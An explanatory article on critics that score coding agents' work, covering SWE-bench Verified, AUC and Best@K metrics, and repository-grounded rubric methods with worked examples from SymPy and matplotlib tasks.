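# Rubric-based critics for coding agents, and whether they carry over from benchmarks to real codebases

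## What a critic grades and how its accuracy is measured

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software repository, reading files, running commands and editing code until it declares the task finished. A critic is any model or procedure that scores this work. Developers can use the score to choose among several attempts at a task or to select runs for training a new model. Much research on critics relies on public benchmarks, where tests determine whether an attempt succeeded. The question of transfer is whether a critic built on that kind of data stays accurate on another kind, such as the daily work of a software team.

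A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. Suppose an agent submits a patch, which is a set of code changes, and the existing tests all pass. This is weak evidence that the patch works, because none of those tests covers the expression. The human developer's fix came with a one-line test that does, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces. Until someone writes that test, the maintainer has to judge the agent's patch on other grounds.

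The patch usually reaches the maintainer as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project's main code. The maintainer can read the changes and the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's run with its messages, tool calls and results. They can use the trajectory to check whether the agent ever ran `kernS` on the failing input. Trajectories are long, though. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected successful trajectories that averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) cites a newer benchmark of long tasks whose trajectories run from 53 to 532 turns. A critic is meant to do some of this reading for the maintainer.

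### SWE-bench Verified, and why tests are not enough

The `kernS` bug comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python repositories that is usually used to test critics of coding agents. Each task is based on a pull request that maintainers merged. The agent receives the text of the bug report and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check that the bug is gone, while tests that passed both before and after check that nothing else broke. A patch succeeds only if it passes both groups, and this pass-or-fail result is its test verdict.

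To select the 500 tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the older, larger SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and the most severe rating counted. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The remaining set is cleaner but narrow. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the web framework Django supplies nearly half of the tasks and that five repositories supply over 80%. About 87% are bug fixes, and the screeners judged that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten tasks within an hour. SWE-bench had also included only pull requests that changed the project's tests, so every task in the benchmark has a test that someone eventually wrote. The maintainer looking at the `kernS` patch does not have one.

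By 1 September 2026, the best score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had reached 97.0%, and the company no longer runs new models on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had already recommended dropping it, because of flawed tests and because models had seen solutions during training. The benchmark still matters for critics because most published comparisons use weaker agents' attempts at its 500 tasks.

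Running tests also takes more work than it sounds, because each test needs the right version of the project and its dependencies, and old versions are hard to rebuild. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories, then narrowed these to 11 repositories for which they could build working environments. That took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and it produced 2,438 usable tasks. Even though the benchmark is widely used, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines.

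A test also checks only what its author thought to check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tests cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. Tests mostly don't measure how much code a patch changes or how maintainable the result is. A one-line fix to `kernS` can get the same test result as a fix that also rewrites two neighbouring modules, although the people who review and maintain the code are unlikely to treat the two alike.

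### Kinds of critic

Hu and Chong sort about 25 critics by what they grade and how they work. A critic can grade the outcome, usually the final patch, or the process, looking for bad steps along the way. Some critics are general-purpose language models that work from a prompt (a few follow fixed rules instead), and others are trained for the job. Hu and Chong divide the trained critics into those that return only a number and those that write an assessment.

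Repository-grounded rubrics began as a way to grade outcomes with prompted models. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist of weighted criteria for one specific task. A judge, a second language model working from a prompt, then marks the patch against each criterion without running any code. For the SymPy bug, one criterion might require that `kernS` assign the variable on every path before using it, and another that the patch leave unrelated functions alone.

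Behavioural features describe the agent's process. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 24 of them, including "insufficient testing" and "misunderstood intent", and applies the same list to every task. An agent that never ran `kernS` on the failing expression would probably be labelled with "insufficient testing", however good its patch. A prompted model first assigns the labels, and a smaller model then learns to predict them together with the chance of success. The smaller model takes about one second, compared with 17 for the prompted one, and that speed is much of the reason for training a critic.

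| | Grades the outcome | Grades the process |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Repository-grounded rubrics (Raghavendra and colleagues) | The model that labels behavioural features (Wang and colleagues) |
| Trained, returns a number | Success predictors (Pan and colleagues) | The critic that learns from those labels (Wang and colleagues) |
| Trained, writes text | Smaller models trained to write rubrics (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Verdicts with a written analysis of the run (Hu and Chong) |

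The division between the table's columns is less sharp than it looks, because what a critic reads can differ from what it grades. Pan and colleagues' critic reads the whole trajectory but is trained only to predict whether the tests passed, and Hu and Chong classify it under outcome. Their own model also learns from test verdicts, but they classify it under process because it explains where the run went wrong. For someone choosing a critic, what it reads may be the more practical distinction. A critic that reads trajectories can notice that the agent skipped a check, but it also reads the agent's own account of how well the run went. Raghavendra and colleagues withhold the trajectory from their judge for this reason.

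### Earlier trained critics

Pan and colleagues trained one of the first critics for this kind of work in 2024. They took 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters to answer yes or no to the question of whether the agent had solved the task. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

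When this critic chose among 16 attempts at each task, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. A smaller experiment in the same paper bears on transfer, because the critic helped little when it had not been trained on the agent's own attempts. The critic was normally trained on a mixture of that agent's attempts and attempts by stronger commercial models. When it was trained on the commercial models' attempts alone, success levelled off at around 22% with up to eight attempts to choose from, compared with 27% for the mixture.

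*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a yes-or-no critic of this kind with one that runs code. The code-running critic used a second agent, trained to write ten new tests per task, and ranked patches by how many tests they passed. With 26 attempts per task, the two performed nearly the same, at 43.7% for the code-running critic and 42.8% for the yes-or-no critic, but they failed in different ways. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the best-ranked good patches from the best-ranked bad ones, and a few tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The yes-or-no critic relied heavily on the agent's commentary. In one failed run, it paid most attention to passages where the agent said the fix worked and covered the edge cases. Its result still fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it saw only the patch, so the trajectory, commentary included, helps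 the critic more often than it misleads.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two in a hybrid that reached 51.0%. It keeps only the patches that the yes-or-no critic ranks near the top, orders them by tests passed, and breaks ties by the critic's score.

Grading by checklist came to coding agents from work on chatbots. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for individual health conversations and a language model graded chatbot answers against them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) turned each user instruction into a checklist and used the resulting grades to train a chat model. Repository-grounded rubrics apply the idea to patches, but the checklist's author has to look at the code first.

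### AUC

A critic's accuracy must be measured against a standard of success that does not come from the critic. That standard can be the test verdict or a real-world outcome. The real-world outcomes here are whether maintainers merged the pull request and code survival, which is the share of the agent's changed lines still present in the final merged change. Wang and colleagues attach these outcomes to segments. A segment is the part of a trajectory from one user request to the point where the agent says it has finished, and a long conversation can contain many. A critic that is accurate against tests may not be accurate against merges, so every accuracy figure should be reported with the standard used.

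The most common measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the critic scores a random success above a random failure. Suppose a critic gives three successful attempts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three failed attempts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success scores higher in all but one, where 0.4 is paired with 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half, and a critic that guesses gets 0.5 on average.

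AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change with the threshold for accepting an attempt. Measures that do depend on the threshold can make a critic look better than it is. F1, for instance, combines precision (the share of accepted attempts that are good) with recall (the share of good attempts that the critic accepts). If 69% of attempts succeed, a critic that accepts everything has a precision of 0.69, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison on SWE-bench Verified, every critic had an F1 of 0.81 or 0.82, while their AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.66.

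How far from 0.5 does an AUC have to be before it means something? With n1 successes and n2 failures, a critic that guesses has an AUC that scatters around 0.5 with a standard error of

√( (n1 + n2 + 1) / (12 · n1 · n2) )

With three successes and three failures, the standard error is √(7/108), or about 0.25, so the 0.89 above is only one and a half standard errors better than guessing. There are 20 ways to order the three successes and three failures, and two of them give 0.89 or better, so guessing would do at least as well one time in ten. The standard error falls to 0.058 with 50 of each and to 0.018 with 500 of each.

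The standard error depends on how evenly the attempts split between successes and failures, as well as on how many there are. A thousand attempts with only ten failures have a standard error of 0.092, which is larger than that of a hundred attempts split evenly. A team whose pull requests nearly all get merged will soon face this problem. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but several attempts at the same task are not, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

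### Best@K and the mixed-outcome subset

A good AUC does not guarantee that a critic can choose between attempts at the same task. For example, a critic might score ten attempts at an easy task, nine of which succeed, and ten at a hard task, one of which succeeds. Suppose it scores every easy attempt above every hard one, but gives the easy task's only failure the highest score and the hard task's only success the lowest. It would then pick a failure as the best attempt at each task. Its AUC would still be 0.81, because the nine easy successes outscore the nine hard failures, which accounts for 81 of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure.

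Best@K directly measures how well a critic chooses among an agent's attempts. The agent makes K attempts at each task, the critic picks the one it scores highest, and Best@K is the share of tasks on which that pick succeeds. It should be read alongside Random@K, the success rate of a random pick, and Pass@K, the share of tasks with at least one success among the K attempts. No critic's Best@K can exceed Pass@K.

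On many tasks the critic's choice makes no difference, because all K attempts succeed or all fail. Some researchers therefore report results only on tasks with at least one success and at least one failure, called the mixed-outcome subset. This is a sensible way to compare critics, but it makes the gains look larger. Suppose there are ten tasks with four attempts each. All attempts succeed on five tasks, all fail on two, and half succeed on the remaining three. If the critic picks a successful attempt on two of those three, it scores 67% on the mixed subset, against 50% for a random pick, a gain of 17 points. On all ten tasks it scores 70% against 65%, a gain of 5 points. The gain on the whole set equals the gain on the subset multiplied by the subset's share of the tasks.

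Wang and colleagues report that their best critic reaches a Best@8 of 73.8%, 15.9 points above a blind pick, on a mixed-outcome subset of 148 tasks. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so the gain across all of them is about 4.7 points. Because the subset is small, the 73.8% also has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

Critics can be compared across papers by how much of the gap between a blind pick and a perfect one they close, a fraction that is the same on the subset and on the whole set. For Wang and colleagues, it is 15.9 of a possible 42.1 points, or 38%. Pan and colleagues raised the solve rate from 20.6% to 32.0% with a ceiling of 42.8%, which closes about half the gap if the agent's single-attempt rate is used as the blind pick. By the same calculation, the hybrid of Jain and colleagues closes about 55%. The comparison is rough because the agents and the number of attempts differ,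 but Wang and colleagues have the smallest fraction despite the second-largest gain in points, after the hybrid's. When an agent already solves 97% of a benchmark on a single attempt, even a perfect critic can add at most 3 points.

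## Writing a checklist from the repository

A maintainer judging a patch to unfamiliar code usually reads the surrounding files first to learn what a correct fix must do. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI leave this reading to the agent that writes the rubric, and the agent finishes the rubric before it sees any patch.

### From issue to score

In the main experiments, the rubric writer was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with up to 30 turns per task and tools for searching files, reading code and running commands. It worked on the repository as it stood before the human developer's patch. It could read the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the patch or the project's version history. It was instructed to find the relevant code, think about what a solution would involve, and save one file of criteria on four axes, without solving the task.

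| Axis | Criteria per task | What the criteria check |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | The edits are in the right place, small, and sufficient for the fix |
| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue asks |
| Integrity | 3–6 | The patch does not weaken tests, rename things wholesale, add dependencies or break public interfaces |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The changed code implies the right behaviour when it runs, including on edge cases |

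Each criterion checks one thing and has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). It has to make sense on its own and name actual files, functions or values, because the judge can't look anything up.

The judge, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, reads the issue, the criteria and the diff, which is the line-by-line listing of what the patch changes. It gives each criterion a mark s of 0 or 1. With weights w, the patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it satisfies:

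S = (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + … + wn·sn) / (w1 + w2 + … + wn)

The critic uses the same rubric for every attempt at a task and picks the attempt with the highest S. If the agent fails to produce a valid rubric file, every attempt gets 0, so the critic has no basis for choosing among them.

### A patch that stops the crash and loses the plot

Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, lets users place a small plot (an inset) inside a larger one. The SWE-bench Verified task matplotlib-26291 is about a crash when saving such a figure with the option `bbox_inches='tight'`, which trims the margins. While trimming, matplotlib calls the code that positions the inset but does not pass it a renderer, the object it needs to measure sizes. That code tries to get a renderer through `self.figure`, which is empty.

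One attempt by Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, returns a box of zero width and height whenever the renderer is missing or an error occurs. This stops the crash and passes the benchmark's tests, but the trimming step now ignores the inset, so the inset may be in the wrong place in the saved figure.

Claude's rubric for this task has 22 criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues name four that the zero-size box violates: the fix should preserve the inset's position and size (R4), work for sizes in inches and in percentages (SA4), work when saving with the tight option (SA5), and leave existing users' code working (R3).

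Matplotlib's own solution in version 3.10.7, as Debian's *inset_locator.py* shows, fetches a real renderer from the figure when it receives none, and then measures the inset as usual. It never sets `self.figure`, although FC1 and FC3 in the rubric require this, as do R1 and SA2 on a strict reading.

The published rubric does not list its weights, so the ones below are illustrative: 3 for each spec alignment criterion, 2 for file change and runtime, and 1 for integrity. The marks are those a judge would give if it read each criterion strictly.

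| Criteria | Total weight | Zero-size box | Matplotlib 3.10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inset keeps its place and size, in all uses (R3, R4, SA4, SA5) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fix works by setting `self.figure` (FC1, FC3, R1, SA2) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 14 criteria | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Score | 44 | 25/44 = 0.57 | 35/44 = 0.80 |

A critic choosing between these two would pick the right one, although both patches get the same test results. The `self.figure` criteria don't affect this choice because neither patch satisfies them. But they could lead the critic to the wrong choice if the pool included a third patch that set `self.figure` but failed SA4 and SA5. That patch would score 0.86 and beat matplotlib's solution, because it would lose 6 points instead of 9.

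### Choosing among 16 attempts

To test the rubrics as critics, Raghavendra and colleagues had two agents make 16 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent ran on Qwen3-32B and the other on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a related model specialised for code. They compared the rubrics with four other critics, again using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wherever a critic needed an exploring agent or a judge. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the chosen attempt.

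| Way of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Self-consistency: the patch whose text is most like the other 15 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Generated tests: an agent explores the repository and writes at least ten tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Patch similarity: an agent writes its own fix, and the judge rates each attempt's closeness to it from 1 to 5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Patch classifier: the judge reads the issue and the patch and estimates whether the patch is correct | 37.1 | 50.2 |
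| Repository-grounded rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice (Pass@16) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics close 62.5% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice for Qwen3-32B and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. The patch classifier, the best alternative, closes 50% and 41%. It trails the rubrics by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or roughly 18 and 20 tasks out of 500. The rubrics' lead is modest given a standard error of about 2.2 points on each result, though finding it with both agents strengthens the evidence somewhat.

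It is a little surprising that the patch classifier, which never sees the repository, beats both rivals that begin by exploring it. Exploration evidently has to produce something that separates good patches from bad ones. Generated tests have to run, fail on the bad patches and pass on the good ones. Comparing attempts with a model's own fix penalises correct patches that take a different approach. A checklist can avoid both problems if its criteria allow other approaches. A simple combination of rubrics and generated tests chose patches better than either did alone, as with Jain and colleagues' hybrid.

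These results come from 2025 models, and from agents that solved a quarter to two fifths of the tasks on a single attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested stronger agents, with one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Choosing at random among the three attempts solved 76.1% of tasks, and always choosing the best attempt would have solved 84.4%. The critic, a prompted model without a repository-grounded rubric, reached 78.2%, only 1.4 points more than always taking Claude's attempt. A perfect critic could have gained only 8.3 points, compared with 28.8 points for the 16 attempts by Qwen3-32B. The gains from rubrics in the table above are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would gain.

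### What the repository and the writer contribute

When Claude wrote its criteria from the issue alone, Best@16 fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, the drop to 36.6% erased the rubric's advantage over the patch classifier, which scored 37.1%. For Qwen3-Coder, the drop was smaller than the standard error, and the issue-only rubric still beat the classifier. The evidence that exploring the repository matters is therefore fairly good for the weaker agent but thin for the stronger one.

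Criteria written with access to the repository are more specific. For one SymPy task, Claude without the repository asked that the patch target the code paths that handle relational operators. After searching the parsing folder and reading the relevant file, it asked for a `visit_Compare` method in the `EvaluateFalseTransformer` class. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair for a Django issue. The ungrounded criterion requires the patch to touch the right code path, while the grounded one specifies the file, the interface to preserve and the edge case to handle. A judge that sees only a diff can't easily tell whether a code path is the right one, so the ungrounded criterion is hard to apply.

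Which model wrote the rubric mattered more than whether it had access to the repository. On Qwen3-Coder's attempts, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all led to a Best@16 of about 54%. Rubrics by two open coding models, Qwen3-Coder itself and Meta's Code World Model, led to about 45%, and those by Qwen3-32B to about 43%. The last two figures are worse than the result from self-consistency, which picks the patch that most resembles the others and needs no rubric or judge.

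Qwen3-32B's failure to produce valid rubric files explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. It produced a valid file for only 74.6% of tasks, compared with 97.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the critic chose at random on the remaining quarter of tasks, and those tasks were otherwise typical, its success rate on tasks with a valid rubric would still be only about 44%.

Training narrows the difference. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 trajectories in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored a repository and wrote a rubric. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model as a yes-or-no patch classifier on 4,696 attempts labelled by tests. The trained rubric writer chose clearly better patches than either the classifier or the model before training. It also made fewer formatting errors, and the number of criteria it wrote became similar to Claude's.

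This is encouraging for anyone without a large set of tested attempts, because the rubric writer learned from Claude's examples and did not need test verdicts. However, the comparison somewhat favours the rubric writer. In the general set-up, GPT-5 marks the patches against every rubric, so the small model replaces only Claude, while the trained classifier works alone.

The choice of judge matters far less, because most of the difficult reasoning goes into writing the rubric. With Claude's rubrics and Qwen3-Coder's attempts, Best@16 was 52.6% with GPT-5-mini, 54.2% with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and 55.0% at high effort. These differences are about the size of the standard error.

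### What a rubric costs

Writing a rubric took Claude about 23 model calls and cost $0.245 on average, and scoring one patch cost $0.003. The total for 16 attempts at a task was $0.293, compared with $0.515 for generated tests and $0.736 for patch similarity. Patch similarity was expensive partly because the agent needed up to 50 turns to write a usable fix of its own.

Most of the cost is in writing the rubric, so the cost per patch depends on how many patches share one. With 16 attempts, it is under two cents each. A team that checks a single pull request pays the full 25 cents. The patch classifier needs no rubric and presumably costs about as much as the marking, or about five cents for 16 patches. On these figures, the rubric's lead of 3.5 to 4 points costs about an extra 25 cents per task.

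A later version of the method costs about the same, but only with prompt caching, where model providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the rubrics and paid a median of $0.25 each. At full price the same calls would have cost $1.16. Caching saves this much because an exploring agent resends its growing history at every turn. When they ran 44 tasks both with and without caching, the run without it cost three times as much.

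### Specific criteria that still allow other solutions

Gerek and colleagues work at Faros AI, a company that sells analytics for engineering teams. They wanted to compare agents on a customer's own repositories, so they needed rubric scores that could serve as measurements. A criterion that every attempt fails does no harm when a critic only picks the best of 16 attempts. In a measurement, the same criterion lowers every score, and it lowers some agents' scores more than others' if the agents tend to write code differently.

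The four `self.figure` criteria in the matplotlib example show how rubrics become over-prescriptive. The writer is supposed to name exact files and symbols, and it usually has a fix in mind by the time it writes, so it describes that fix. Other published rubrics have the same problem. One for a Django task confines the change to a method between two line numbers. In a rubric for another matplotlib task, one criterion accepts a fix in either of two classes, but another requires a change to the file that contains only one of them.

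Gerek and colleagues keep the four axes, the weights and the judge's prompt, and add a long set of instructions for the writer. The main rule is that any correct implementation must be able to satisfy every criterion. A criterion may name a location, a function or a particular technique only if the issue itself requires it. Otherwise it should allow the logic to appear anywhere reasonable in the diff. The writer may give weight 3 only to something the patch would be wrong without. Added tests and changelog entries get weight 1 at most, since a fix can be correct without them.

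Under these rules, the four `self.figure` criteria might become one, requiring that the patch make a real renderer available when the caller passes none. Matplotlib's solution and a patch that sets `self.figure` both satisfy this, but the zero-size box does not. If the new criterion had a weight of 3, matplotlib's solution would score 38/38 and the zero-size box 25/38, or 0.66. The gap would widen from 0.23 to 0.34.

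The instructions are partly the work of a program. Gerek and colleagues wrote a first version by hand and then used GEPA, a tool that tries out a prompt, has a model analyse the failures, and proposes revisions. GEPA worked with 185 benchmark tasks and 809 patches whose test verdicts were known, and it rated each version of the instructions as follows:

- A patch that passes the tests contributes its rubric score, so anything below 1 counts against the instructions.
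- A patch that fails the tests contributes 1 if its rubric score is below 1, and 0 if its score is perfect.

This penalizes over-prescriptive criteria, because each one that a passing patch fails lowers the rating. It does much less to discourage weak criteria. A failing patch that scores 0.95 counts as fully caught, the same as one that scores 0.2, so lowering a bad patch's score further doesn't improve the rating. The best version of the instructions was rated 0.897 on tasks set aside for the comparison, against 0.838 for the handwritten version.

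The rules do not remove the problem, because the rest of the prompt still contains an older, conflicting instruction to tie every criterion to exact paths and symbols. In the rubric for the Django task django-14122, two criteria that make up a quarter of the weight describe the mechanism of the project's own fix, down to the name of an internal variable. More broadly, among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the human fix scored 0.872 on average and those written differently scored 0.777, with the largest difference on the file change axis. Some of the differently written patches may be worse, but this pattern is what one would expect if many criteria still describe one particular solution. Claude may also have seen the human fixes during training, since all of these tasks were public by then.

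### What the judge sees, and how the marks add up

Because the judge cannot open the repository, the criteria must include any context required to grade the patch. For example, the zero-size box patch does not show the function that looks for a renderer in `self.figure`, since that function is in another file, so the judge has this information only because it is in the rubric. A looser rubric, with less specific criteria, provides less of this context.

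Working from the diff also limits which criteria are useful. The matplotlib rubric includes a runtime criterion that repeated calls must not corrupt the program's state, which is hard to establish from a few changed lines. Gerek and colleagues tell the writer to avoid claims about the results of running the code unless a visible pattern in the diff directly implies them. For example, a criterion can require a branch that handles a missing value, instead of the vaguer requirement that the program no longer crash. They also hide the weights and axes from the judge so that a criterion's importance does not influence how the judge marks it.

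With the weighted share, however, a patch can fail a must-have criterion and still score well. Under the illustrative weights above, a patch that fails only SA5 would score 41/44, or 0.93, even though it doesn't work in the situation the bug report describes.

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 open-ended engineering tasks, avoids this with gating criteria. Each task has a rubric of 7 to 57 statements about the outcome, with a median of 22. Of the 1,287 criteria, 374 are gating, about six per task, and an attempt passes only if it satisfies every gating criterion for its task. This rule would reject the zero-size box if SA5 were gating, but it would also reject matplotlib's own solution if SA2 were, so gating makes sense only when someone has checked that the gating criteria are necessary. Gating also produces only a pass or a fail, which does not help to choose among attempts that all pass.

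### How many criteria to write

The ranges in Raghavendra and colleagues' prompt total 13 to 26 criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 20 on average. The researchers argue that longer rubrics separate patches more finely. Two patches that meet 18 and 15 of 22 criteria can be told apart, but they might tie on a list of five. The results only partly support this argument, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote far fewer criteria than Claude and its rubrics worked about as well.

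Gerek and colleagues set the number by the size of the human fix. If L is the number of lines that the reference patch adds or removes, the target is

N = min(60, 8 + L/12), rounded to a whole number

The median fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 7 lines, which sets a target of 9 criteria. The largest changes 232 lines, for a target of 27. A fix would have to change more than 600 lines to reach the cap of 60. The rubric writer is given the target but not the content of the reference patch, and can write more or fewer criteria. The resulting rubrics had a median of 10 criteria.

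They chose this formula after comparing it with two other rules on the 44 tasks from Sphinx, a documentation tool. One let the agent decide, and the other used 8 + 6 ln L.

| Rule | Criteria per rubric (mean) | AUC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 12.3 | 0.754 |
| 8 + 6 ln L | 22.8 | 0.754 |
| min(60, 8 + L/12) | 10.4 | 0.751 |

Doubling the number of criteria made no difference to how well the scores separated passing from failing patches. One likely reason is that the weights already allow fine distinctions. Ten criteria with an average weight of 2 add up to 20 points, so the score can take about 20 values. Gerek and colleagues preferred the linear formula because it gave the shortest rubrics, followed the size of the change most closely, and produced marks that varied least when the grading was repeated. However, the comparison is small, and no Sphinx fix in it changed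 more than 107 lines, so it doesn't show whether larger changes need longer rubrics.

For an issue that someone has already resolved, L comes from the project's history. New work has no reference patch, and Gerek and colleagues say that a rule independent of the solution would have to replace the formula, but they don't propose one. The obvious candidate is the rule they tested first, which let the agent decide how many criteria to write. It wrote between 10 and 16 per task, and the scores were as accurate as with either formula. The fixed ranges per axis in the original prompt would also work, since they don't depend on a solution. Using the line count of the patch under review would be a mistake, because a coding agent's needless changes would then alter the checklist meant to catch them.

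## Checking checklist scores against tests and repeated runs

Gerek and colleagues use rubric scores as measurements, so they had to define what a score measures and check how far they could trust it.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Their definition starts from an ideal list of every requirement that follows from the task and that a reader could check from the issue and the diff. Each requirement is weighted as a maintainer who knows the repository would weight it. A patch's true score is the weighted share of this list that it meets. Nobody writes down the full list, so a model writes a rubric that tries to sample from it. A score of 0.8 estimates that the patch meets 80% of the task's requirements by weight. It does not mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests or that four fifths of the work is done.

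This estimate has two sources of error, which Gerek and colleagues call item-sampling error and rating error. Item-sampling error occurs when the rubric omits a requirement or includes a criterion that a correct patch need not meet. Rating error occurs when the judge marks a criterion wrongly. In the illustrative scoring of the matplotlib crash, matplotlib's own solution got 0.80 because four criteria required the patch to set `self.figure`, so the missing 0.20 is all item-sampling error. It would have been a rating error for the judge to decide that the zero-size box keeps the inset in place.

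Tests can show whether patches with higher checklist scores pass more often, but a pass or a fail cannot show whether a patch's true score is nearer to 0.6 or 0.7.

### Agreement with tests on the same task

Gerek and colleagues collected 7,299 patches with test verdicts that fifteen systems had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between June 2024 and December 2025. About half the patches passed. The weakest system solved 25.2% of the tasks it attempted and the strongest 79.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric per task, and GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, marked 7,291 of the patches once each. The other eight were too long for it to read.

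They then computed a separate AUC for each of the 400 tasks that had both a passing and a failing patch, since AUC requires both, and averaged the results. The mean was 0.826 (95% interval 0.805 to 0.847), which means that a passing patch scored higher than a failing patch for the same task about five times in six. The researchers had used 85 of the 500 tasks to tune the rubric writer's instructions, so they repeated the calculation without those tasks and got 0.838. The tuning tasks alone gave 0.760, so there is no sign that tuning inflated the result.

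Results varied widely around the average. The scores ordered the patches perfectly on 27% of the tasks and did no better than chance on 9%. Some of this variation is noise, since a task has at most fifteen patches. On a task with three passes and twelve failures, a critic that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.19.

The mean also varied by project. It was 0.868 on Django, which supplies 188 of the 400 tasks, and about 0.79 on the other eleven projects combined. On Requests, a library for sending web requests, it was 0.578, but Requests has only eight tasks, so the interval is wide (0.41 to 0.74).

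Three of the rubric's four axes predict the tests about equally well on their own.

| Criteria used | Mean AUC within tasks |
|---|---|
| File change | 0.773 |
| Spec alignment | 0.766 |
| Runtime | 0.760 |
| Integrity | 0.583 |
| All four | 0.826 |

Integrity criteria do little to predict whether a patch passes the tests, because a patch can leave the tests, dependencies and public interfaces alone without fixing anything. A maintainer may still care about these criteria, so agreement with tests is a poor measure of their value.

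### Why a pooled AUC of 0.886 is not better

Raghavendra and colleagues report an AUC of 0.886 for their rubrics on Qwen3-32B's attempts. This figure is pooled, meaning it compares every passing attempt with every failing one, even across different tasks. Higher scores on easy tasks are enough to raise a pooled AUC, so 0.886 is not necessarily a better result than 0.826.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, worked out how much this matters. If w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task, then

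pooled AUC = w · (AUC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUC across tasks)

With ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, w was about 0.07%. The pooled figure therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between attempts at different tasks, which nobody choosing between patches would make. On another collection of runs, a predictor based only on how often each agent had failed each task reached a pooled AUC of 0.945. It used no information about the attempt it was scoring, so within a task it did no better than chance.

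Rubric scores depend on the attempt, but task difficulty can still affect them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a model checking patches was more lenient on easy issues, which would raise an AUC pooled across issues. Best@16 compares attempts at the same issue, so it is better evidence for the rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues.

### Ranking systems by their failed patches

A system's average score over all its patches would mostly reflect its success rate, so Gerek and colleagues ranked the systems by their average score on failed patches alone. This ranking had a correlation of 0.968 with the ranking by success rate, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was still 0.914 on 42 tasks that every system failed, so the result does not come only from stronger systems failing on different tasks.

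The natural explanation is that stronger systems come closer even when they fail, but a judge that favours their more polished code could produce the same ranking. The individual test results give the first explanation some support, since patches that passed none of the tests for the requested fix averaged 0.474, while those that passed some averaged 0.719. But 2,999 of the 3,606 failed patches passed none, and the ranking was just as strong among these, where the tests cannot be used to tell whether one failure is better than another.

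The systems also differ widely in ability. It is easier to tell a system with a 25% success rate from one with a 79% rate than to choose between two products with similar rates, and software teams are more likely to face the harder comparison.

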